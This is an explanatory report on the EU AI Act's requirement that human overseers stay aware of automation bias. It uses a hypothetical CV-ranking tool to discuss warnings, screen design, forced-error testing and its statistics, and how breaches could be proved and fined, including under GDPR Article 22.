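The warning needs to appear on the screen as well as in the manual. To monitor a system, overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). If the warning is only on page 41 of a manual, a recruiter who never gets the manual won't have the information, and one who does probably won't notice it. The firm could show a short version of the warning beside each applicant with a career break.

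Under Article 9(5), the firm should first try to reduce the 30% error rate for one group by correcting how the tool treats career breaks, even if it has a good warning. The warning should cover the errors that remain after that correction.

### The screen, the exercise and the deployer's conditions

The screen shows applications in random order, because a list sorted by rank would reveal the tool's opinion. The recruiter has to choose "interview" or "do not interview" before seeing the tool's rank and recommendation, and one sentence on the screen explains why. Designs of this kind reduced over-reliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, but later results were mixed, so the firm has to test its own version.

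This design requires recruiters to read all 2,400 applications a week, which takes 80 hours at two minutes each. The chain probably bought the tool so that they could read fewer. A quicker version would have recruiters give their own view before seeing the ranking only for applicants with career breaks and a random tenth of the others. If a tenth of applicants have career breaks, that comes to 456 applications and about 15 hours. But recruiters would see the ranking first for the other 1,944 and could easily miss errors there.

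The training exercise contains 20 sample applications. The tool ranks three applicants too high and three too low, and the recruiter gets feedback after each decision. The exercise includes both kinds of error because people in Bahner and colleagues' experiments improved only at catching the kind of failure they had practised. It also gives the tool's real error rate, about 5%, because six errors in 20 could otherwise make recruiters distrust the tool too much.

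The instructions for use set these conditions for the chain:

- Recruiters have at least two minutes per application on average, because time pressure contributes to automation bias.
- They complete the exercise before first use and every six months, with new samples, because the effect of a single session may fade.
- They may depart from the ranking without a manager's approval, because people who fear the consequences of overriding a system may follow it against their own judgement.
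- One named recruiter is responsible for each decision. When Gaube and colleagues documented oversight of a tool that scores video interviews, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other.
- The chain reports suspected misrankings to the firm every month, because the firm can't correct a pattern it doesn't know about.

No experiment establishes that two minutes is the right amount of time. One experiment in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) limited participants to 45 seconds per two-page CV, because recruiters reportedly spend less than a minute on average. HR employees working without advice under this limit judged 68% of applicants correctly. This suggests 45 seconds is too short for a reliable check, but the firm would have to try several limits to find a better one.

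### Checklists, user studies and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect testing methods to range from simple checklists to experiments with overseers. Their example of a checklist item is that the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs". An auditor can check this in minutes, but the weak warning would arguably pass even if every recruiter ignored it.

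It is also hard to make a checklist complete. Langer and colleagues point out that it could go into endless detail about overseers' skills and working conditions, including how long they may work without a break. It's unclear how often an auditor should repeat the checks.

A user study provides more direct evidence. Overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice and correct wrong outputs. An experiment also compares designs, such as two kinds of explanation. These methods can show whether oversight works, but they need specialists and many hours of participants' time. Results from a hiring tool may be of little use for judging a medical one, and a reliable conclusion may require several studies.

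Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. But a clear result can also be misleading, because the firm could confidently tick "warning supplied" and still have recruiters who accept almost every error. It would be safer to use the checklist for things an auditor can see, such as whether the warning appears on the screen, and to test people's behaviour whenever a missed error could seriously harm someone.

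A provider would have to test whether recruiters notice the errors, because asking them is not enough. In Cecil and colleagues' first experiment, participants who followed wrong advice rated its quality about as highly as those who followed correct advice.

Langer and colleagues warn that, without agreed standards, a provider could justify any oversight arrangement in hindsight as the "best possible" one. The provider can guard against this by writing down its pass mark before the test, as Article 9(8) requires for metrics and thresholds in general. The draft European standard on human oversight has a clause on testing for automation bias, but providers can't yet rely on it.

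### Designing a forced error test

The firm enlists 30 experienced recruiters and randomly assigns ten to each of three groups. One group uses the tool with the whole package, another uses it with an ordinary ranked list, and the third reads the applications without the tool. All three groups get the same average time per application. Comparing the first two groups shows what the package adds, and the third group's results show how hard the applications are.

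Each recruiter decides on 200 applications. The tool is wrong about ten of them, which matches its real error rate of 5%. Six of the ten errors concern applicants with career breaks, in line with the firm's earlier check, and they include rankings that are too high and too low. The firm uses mistakes the tool has made, because recruiters would catch obvious, invented ones too easily. It also keeps these applications out of the training exercise.

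The test needs the 190 correct recommendations as much as the ten wrong ones. Without them, a recruiter who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score. They also make errors rare, as they are in real use. A test with ten errors in 20 applications would take 40 minutes instead of more than six hours, but recruiters would soon learn to expect mistakes.

In total, the three groups spend 200 hours reading applications. Suppose they produce these results:

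| Group | Right decisions where the tool was wrong (of 100) | Wrong decisions where the tool was right (of 1,900) | All wrong decisions (of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool with ordinary list | 40 | 38 | 98 |
| Tool with package | 60 | 48 | 88 |
| No tool | 75 | 190 | 215 |

Recruiters without the tool got 25 of the 100 difficult applications wrong, so the tool can't be responsible for every error made with it. Recruiters with the ordinary list got 60 wrong, 35 more than those without the tool. Recruiters with the package got 40 wrong, which reduced the excess to 15. If the firm had tested only recruiters with the package, it wouldn't have known how many of the 40 errors the tool had caused or how many errors the package had prevented.

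Cecil and colleagues' experiment with HR employees shows why the group without the tool is useful. Participants judged 16 CVs. The advice came from either software or a colleague, and 75% of it was right. When the advice was wrong, participants followed it 44% of the time. But people without advice were wrong 32% of the time, so the wrong advice added only about 12 percentage points of error.

HR employees did no better than students in these experiments. When the advice was wrong, students decided correctly 58% of the time and employees 56%. When it was correct, the figures were 73% and 71%. The firm could therefore save money by trying out the test on students, but the final test should involve recruiters, who may behave differently in longer reviews and with a tool they know.

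The invented test measures decisions, but Article 14(4)(b) concerns awareness. The firm could also ask recruiters to describe automation bias and estimate how many of the tool's errors they missed. A recruiter who missed six and guesses "none" isn't very aware of her own over-reliance, even if she can define automation bias. The firm should ask these questions after the last application, because asking them earlier would remind recruiters to be careful.

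### Why small tests mislead

Suppose the firm tests one recruiter, who catches 8 of 10 planted errors. Her observed catch rate is 80%, but the 95% exact confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 44% to 97%. At a true rate of 44%, she would still catch 8 or more of 10 errors about 2.5% of the time. The firm therefore can't tell from this test whether she would normally miss more than half of the errors or hardly any.

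With 80 of 100 errors caught, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. This rules out a true rate of 50%, but doesn't show that recruiters meet a pass mark of 75%. The firm should therefore decide in advance whether the observed rate or the lower end of the interval has to reach the pass mark.

The same caution applies to comparing groups. If one group catches six of ten errors and the other catches four, the difference could easily be chance. If they catch 60 and 40 errors out of 100 each, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 6 to 34 points. A test with 100 errors per group has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 40% to 60%.

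These calculations assume that each caught or missed error is independent of the others. In practice, a careless recruiter may miss nearly all ten of hers. Statisticians allow for this by estimating an effective number of errors:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the total number of planted errors, *m* is the number per recruiter, and *ρ* measures how similar one recruiter's results are to each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). With 100 errors, ten per recruiter and *ρ* = 0.1, the effective number is 53. If 20 recruiters each see five errors, it rises to 71 for the same total reading time. Testing more people for less time each is better, if the firm can find them. The firm should also draw the errors from a large pool, so that one unusually easy application doesn't affect everyone's score.

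Detecting a change in wrong rejections takes even larger samples because they are rare. In the invented results, recruiters with the package rejected 48 right recommendations, compared with 38 without it, and made 88 wrong decisions in total, compared with 98. Both differences could be due to chance. The firm could claim that the package reduced over-reliance, but not that it improved decisions overall. Reliably detecting an overall improvement that small would take about 28,000 applications and more than 900 hours of reading per group.

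Few providers could afford that. More realistically, they could set a limit on harm in advance, such as requiring that the package raise wrongful rejections by no more than two percentage points. In this example, 1,900 correct recommendations per group are enough to rule out an increase of that size. Small providers could share the cost of testing a common design, but each would still need to check it with its own tool.

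### Do recruiters behave the same way in a test?

Recruiters who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual, because they may suspect planted errors and no manager is waiting for a shortlist. At work, as Gaube and colleagues note, productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. But some recruiters may take less care in a test because no real applicant depends on the result. The catch rate in a test could therefore be higher or lower than the catch rate at work.

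Comparing groups partly solves this problem, because the difference between them may still show whether the package helps even if everyone is more careful than usual. But the extra care could also hide the benefit, since people who already check everything have little need for a reminder.

The firm can check the tool's logs for signs that recruiters behave differently at work than they did in the test. Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the chain to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Suppose recruiters averaged 115 seconds per application in the test but average 40 seconds at work, and override the tool half as often. The test result is then weak evidence of how they work day to day, and the chain is probably breaking the two-minute condition.

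The logs don't record which real recommendations were wrong. To estimate that, the chain could have a second recruiter review a random sample of past applications without seeing the ranking or the first decision. At an error rate of 5%, a sample of 400 would contain about 20 wrong recommendations. That is too few to measure precisely what share of them recruiters caught, but enough to reveal a very low share.

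Planting errors in daily work would be more realistic, but AESIA restricts its forced error mode to test environments. In hiring, a planted error about a real applicant could keep that person from getting an interview. The chain could add fictitious applicants instead, but they would take up recruiters' time, and one might take a real applicant's place on a shortlist before anyone removed the fake one. Most providers would do better to combine a realistic test with a review of past decisions.

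### Testing whether awareness lasts

The firm would have to test recruiters again after they have used the tool for months and seen it get most applications right, because one test before sale can't show whether they "remain" aware. If recruiters with the package catch 60% of the tool's errors at the start and 42% six months later, while a group without the package stays at 40%, most of the benefit has disappeared. A smaller drop, from 60% to 50%, could be chance if each test contains 100 errors.

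Repeat testing can also train the recruiters being tested. A recruiter who learns from a test at three months which errors she missed may do better at six months than colleagues who had no test. The firm can avoid this by testing different recruiters each time. If 30 start using the tool together, ten could take their first test after three months, another ten after six and the last ten after a year. The results would then show how recruiters do without practice from earlier tests, although they would still reflect any effect of the refresher exercise every six months.

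If the catch rate falls just before each refresher and recovers afterwards, the firm should shorten the interval. If the rate stays low after the refresher, more frequent reminders probably won't help, and the firm should change the exercise or the screen. It should also compare what recruiters know with what they do. Recruiters who can still explain automation bias after a year but catch no more errors than the comparison group have remained aware of it, but their awareness does little to protect applicants.

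Langer and colleagues leave open how often companies should repeat such tests, and whether a new version or a change of staff should prompt one. For the ranking tool, the firm could first rerun the 1,000 past applications after every update, which it can do without recruiters. If the new version makes the same kinds of error at similar rates, the old test results probably still apply. If it now underrates applicants with foreign qualifications instead of those with career breaks, the warning directs recruiters to the wrong applications, and the firm would have to rewrite the warning and test the package again.

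## How could a breach be proved and punished?

An authority would find it easier to prove that a provider left out a safeguard against automation bias than to prove that the bias occurred. A wrong decision, a quick decision and a long run of approvals can each have another explanation. The maximum fine for a provider is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face a lower maximum. A provider and deployer that avoid a fine under the AI Act can still have a problem under data protection law, which can treat a decision as automated even when a person formally takes it.

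### From Article 14 to a fine

Article 14 itself sets no penalty, but Article 16(a) requires providers to ensure that their high-risk systems comply with the Act's requirements for such systems, including Article 14 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 16*). Article 99(4) sets the maximum fine for providers that fail to do so.

For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The Digital Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are companies slightly too large to count as medium-sized (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). If the software firm behind the applicant-ranking tool is a small company with a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine is €600,000. The maximum is €15 million for a large company with a turnover of €300 million, and €60 million for one with a turnover of €2 billion.

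Actual fines may be much lower. Authorities have to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether the provider was negligent and what safeguards it had. Harm to applicants can raise the fine, but Article 99 allows a fine without it. Member states write the detailed rules, which may also include warnings and other non-monetary measures.

A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces the same maximum, so an authority could also fine a supermarket chain that assigns untrained recruiters to oversee the tool. Article 99(4) does not provide for fining the recruiters themselves. Each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, including those whose officials use AI tools to help decide asylum or benefits claims.

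### Who checks before and after sale?

Before sale, the software's provider checks its own compliance, and nobody outside the firm has to look at the warning or the screen. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, this internal procedure applies to every area listed in Annex III except biometrics. DATUREX's *Annex VI* page lists the steps: the provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and verifies that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation.

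Providers of biometric systems can assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must do the assessment. For medical devices and other regulated products, the assessment under product law also covers Article 14. The Commission can adopt a delegated act to require outside assessment for more of the systems listed in Annex III.

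After a system is sold, national market surveillance authorities investigate possible breaches. The European Commission's *Article 74* page lists specialist authorities for some systems, so a financial supervisor would normally investigate a bank's credit-scoring tool, and a data protection authority would usually investigate a tool for asylum decisions. Authorities have full access to the provider's documentation and data sets. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have not been enough. For automation bias, the user interface and test reports will probably be more useful than the code.

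The amended Article 75, on EUR-Lex, makes the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, solely responsible for supervising AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. There are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and some public and financial uses. If a model developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise the developer and investigate the screen, while a national authority would supervise the supermarket chain and investigate the recruiters' workload. Article 75 requires the two authorities to cooperate.

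### Why one wrong decision proves little

Awareness is a mental state, and courts often have to establish mental states. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of intent in criminal law. But a criminal court examines the accused's own state of mind. Here the accused is the software firm, and the awareness in question is that of a recruiter who works for someone else and may have ignored an excellent warning.

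The firm could therefore argue that it only had to enable her to be aware of automation bias, and didn't have to ensure that she was. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this argument because Article 14 requires effective oversight. They suggest that automation bias could itself be evidence of a breach, but accept that a single decision will rarely be enough to prove that the bias occurred.

In the invented test of the ranking tool, for example, recruiters with the ordinary list made 60 errors where the tool was wrong, 35 more than recruiters made without it. The tool therefore accounted for only 58% of those errors. Even with this unusually good evidence, an authority looking at one rejected applicant couldn't be confident that the tool caused the rejection. And an error that the tool caused does not always come from automation bias, because a careful recruiter may reasonably defer to a tool in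 a hard case.

An authority could re-enact the decisions as an experiment, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be too slow and expensive in most cases. The cost may be manageable for a hiring tool. The invented test took 200 hours of reading, which would cost €10,000 at €50 an hour, plus the specialists' fees. A bigger difficulty is that recruiters who know about the investigation would probably be more careful than usual. The firm may have changed the tool since then, too.

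Standardised tests could make this cheaper. Laux and Ruschemeier compare them to the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure unconscious associations, for example between race and character. Researchers still dispute how well that test predicts behaviour, and the same doubt would apply to a test for automation bias. A recruiter's score would also measure only her general susceptibility, so it wouldn't show whether automation bias led her to reject a particular applicant.

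### When people dispute the right answer

To show that an overseer accepted a wrong output, an authority has to know what the right output was. Laux and Ruschemeier explain this difficulty with a hiring example from *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024). A provider announces that its tool will select every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The tool then selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's own threshold.

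The overseer therefore has numerical evidence of unfairness but may still judge the process fair. With ten women and ten men, the tool would have invited three women and four men, and one more invitation for a woman would have made the rates equal. If every applicant had the same independent 35% chance of an invitation, the women's rate would still fall below 80% of the men's about 36% of the time. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, a gap between 30% and 40% would almost certainly not be due to chance.

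The 80% figure resembles a rule in US federal guidelines on hiring, which *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reproduces. The guidelines say authorities may look at a longer period when the numbers are too small to be reliable. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a study of discrimination by AI agents, notes that the rule ignores sampling error, so small samples easily trigger a warning.

In the EU, the provider's threshold does not bind the overseer. Laux and Ruschemeier write that she would have to consider EU non-discrimination law, under which courts have relied less on statistics and more on context and judicial intuition. If she approves the shortlist, nobody can tell from the approval alone whether she noticed the 75% ratio and decided it was acceptable, or did not look. A short written reason would help to distinguish the two, although she could write one without much thought.

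For tools that assist judges, the problem is even harder. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that only another legal process, such as an appeal, can determine whether a judgment is correct. But many outputs can be checked against a right answer. A biopsy can confirm a tumour, and a CV can be checked for a required driving licence. An authority that wants to prove over-reliance should start with cases like these.

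### What logs and time stamps show

The override rate, the share of outputs that overseers reject or change, is an obvious figure to look for in a system's logs. A rate near zero could mean that the system is excellent or that the overseer is inattentive, as this invented example shows.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 2 | 50 |
| Overrides, all of them correct | 2 | 2 |
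| Override rate | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | 48 |

The logs alone can't separate the two, but the override rate becomes much more informative once the authority knows how often the tool is wrong. Overseers can't catch more errors than the number of outputs they override, so:

$$\text{share of errors caught} \leq \frac{\text{number of overrides}}{\text{number of wrong outputs}}$$

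The overseers caught at most 2 of Tool B's 50 errors, or 4%. An authority could take the expected error rate from the technical documentation, then check it by reviewing a sample of real cases, since the rate may differ in use. A higher override rate would not prove that overseers were careful, because someone who overrode 50 of Tool B's recommendations at random would catch only two or three of its errors on average.

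The records needed to prove a breach may not exist. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, but Article 12 does not expressly require a hiring tool to record how long a recruiter spent on an application or whether she opened it. Without that information, an authority would struggle to detect omission errors.

Article 19 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The AI Office has five years to act on an infringement and can order a company to preserve records, but the company may have lawfully deleted them before an applicant complains.

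Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine time stamps for signs of inattention. Very short review times are the most useful evidence. A recruiter who approved 60 rankings in three minutes can't have read 60 applications. A quick rejection can be correct, however, if the applicant lacks an essential qualification. An interval of 90 seconds proves little, because the recruiter may have been reading the application or answering the phone.

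Even clear signs of inattention do not show whether the provider or the deployer was responsible, but comparing deployers of the same tool could help. If recruiters at 18 of 20 companies approve nearly everything within seconds, the tool's design is a likely cause. If recruiters at only one company do so, its workload or training is a more likely cause.

### Expert testimony and test records

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is currently the only viable way to prove automation bias. A psychologist could review the warning, the screen, the workload and the logs, and testify that these conditions make over-reliance likely. Such testimony would be evidence of a risk, not proof that a particular recruiter over-relied on the system. But if Article 14(4)(b) requires measures that can work under foreseeable conditions, evidence that the provider's measures couldn't work under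 those conditions may be enough to prove a breach.

Experts will sometimes disagree, especially about interface designs with mixed experimental results. Laux and Ruschemeier report that the EU's Court of Justice looked at the experts' credentials and employers in past cases of this kind. Most cases would begin before national authorities and courts. The Court of Justice would review fines imposed by the AI Office and could cancel, reduce or increase them.

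The provider's own test records could be stronger evidence than an expert's opinion. Suppose the software firm found before sale that recruiters accepted 60 of 100 planted errors, then sold the tool without changing it. An authority would have a measured result and evidence that the firm knew about the problem, and that knowledge could increase the fine. A good result would help the firm, but the authority would need to check that the planted errors were realistic and that the firm had not left out failed tests. A firm that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request can face a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

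This could tempt a provider not to test at all, since a bad result becomes evidence against it, but Article 9 requires testing.

### Is a missing measure easier to prove?

Proving that a measure is missing avoids most of these difficulties. An authority can inspect the screen, the instructions for use and the training material without having to find a wrong decision or establish what a recruiter was thinking. If an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must also show that its system complies, under Article 16(k). If the software firm can't identify any measure concerning automation bias, it would probably be in breach on every reading of the clause.

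Failing to show compliance may not be enough on its own to justify a fine. Article 99(10) requires procedural safeguards, and national rules on the burden of proof may differ.

The case is harder when the firm has taken some steps against automation bias. If it put one warning sentence on page 41 of the manual, the authority can easily establish the facts, but the outcome depends on whether the clause requires a notice, awareness or less over-reliance. If the firm supplied a specific warning, a training exercise and a redesigned screen, the authority would need evidence that these measures don't work, and would again face the problems of proving behaviour.

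Early enforcement may therefore focus on providers that did nothing. That would be a reasonable use of limited resources, but providers could conclude that a printed warning is enough to avoid an investigation.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the *SCHUFA* judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a law-firm commentary, explains that this is a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to object before it applies. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it.

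The leading judgment is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, known as *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A person the court calls OQ had applied for a loan and been turned down. SCHUFA had scored how likely OQ was to repay, and argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court disagreed. According to Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR*, it held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract.

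Laux and Ruschemeier plausibly infer that a decision can still count as automated even when the AI Act's oversight duties are met. But their inference goes beyond the judgment, which concerned the company that produced the score, not an employer whose own staff review a ranking. A court could give more weight to a recruiter's review if she had real authority and used it. In a joint opinion on the proposed AI Act, the EU's data protection authorities likewise wrote that qualified human oversight could help ensure respect for Article 22.

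Article 14(4)(b) is about relying too much on an output, while *SCHUFA* is about how strongly the decision depends on it. The overseers of Tool A accepted no wrong recommendations, so there is no sign of over-reliance. Their decisions might still depend strongly on its recommendations, and an accurate tool can make that more likely.

A near-zero override rate is therefore better evidence under Article 22 than under Article 14(4)(b), though still not conclusive. If recruiters record their own assessments before seeing the ranking, and the two usually match, the recruiters may not be relying on the ranking at all. The box where they record those assessments could then help the supermarket chain under both laws.

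The chain would normally be responsible for complying with Article 22, because it decides how to use the applicants' data. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider that only supplies the system has no influence over that processing, so it does not share responsibility unless a contract specifically provides for it. SCHUFA's position was different because it calculated the scores itself.

An Austrian case shows how an authority can prove that a decision was automated. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that an energy supplier first confirmed a customer's online application, then rejected it within about a minute. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement. In September 2025, it held that Article 22 of the GDPR applied both to the supplier's automated screening and to the credit agency KSV1870,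 whose score had been decisive. The case would have been harder if an employee had clicked "reject" after 30 seconds, because the authority would have had to assess how much the employee contributed to the decision.

The Court of Justice ruled on automated decisions again on 27 February 2025, in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet* (C-203/22). The judgment concerns what counts as "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. The judgment could help a rejected applicant find out how a score affected the outcome, but it does not replace the *SCHUFA* test. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change Article 22, because it amends the AI Act and the EU's aviation and machinery regulations, not the GDPR.

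A breach of Article 22 of the GDPR can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This exceeds the maximum for breaching Article 14 or 26 of the AI Act. If a data protection authority has already fined the supermarket chain for the same conduct, Article 99(7) of the AI Act requires the market surveillance authority to take that fine into account, as appropriate, when deciding on its own fine.
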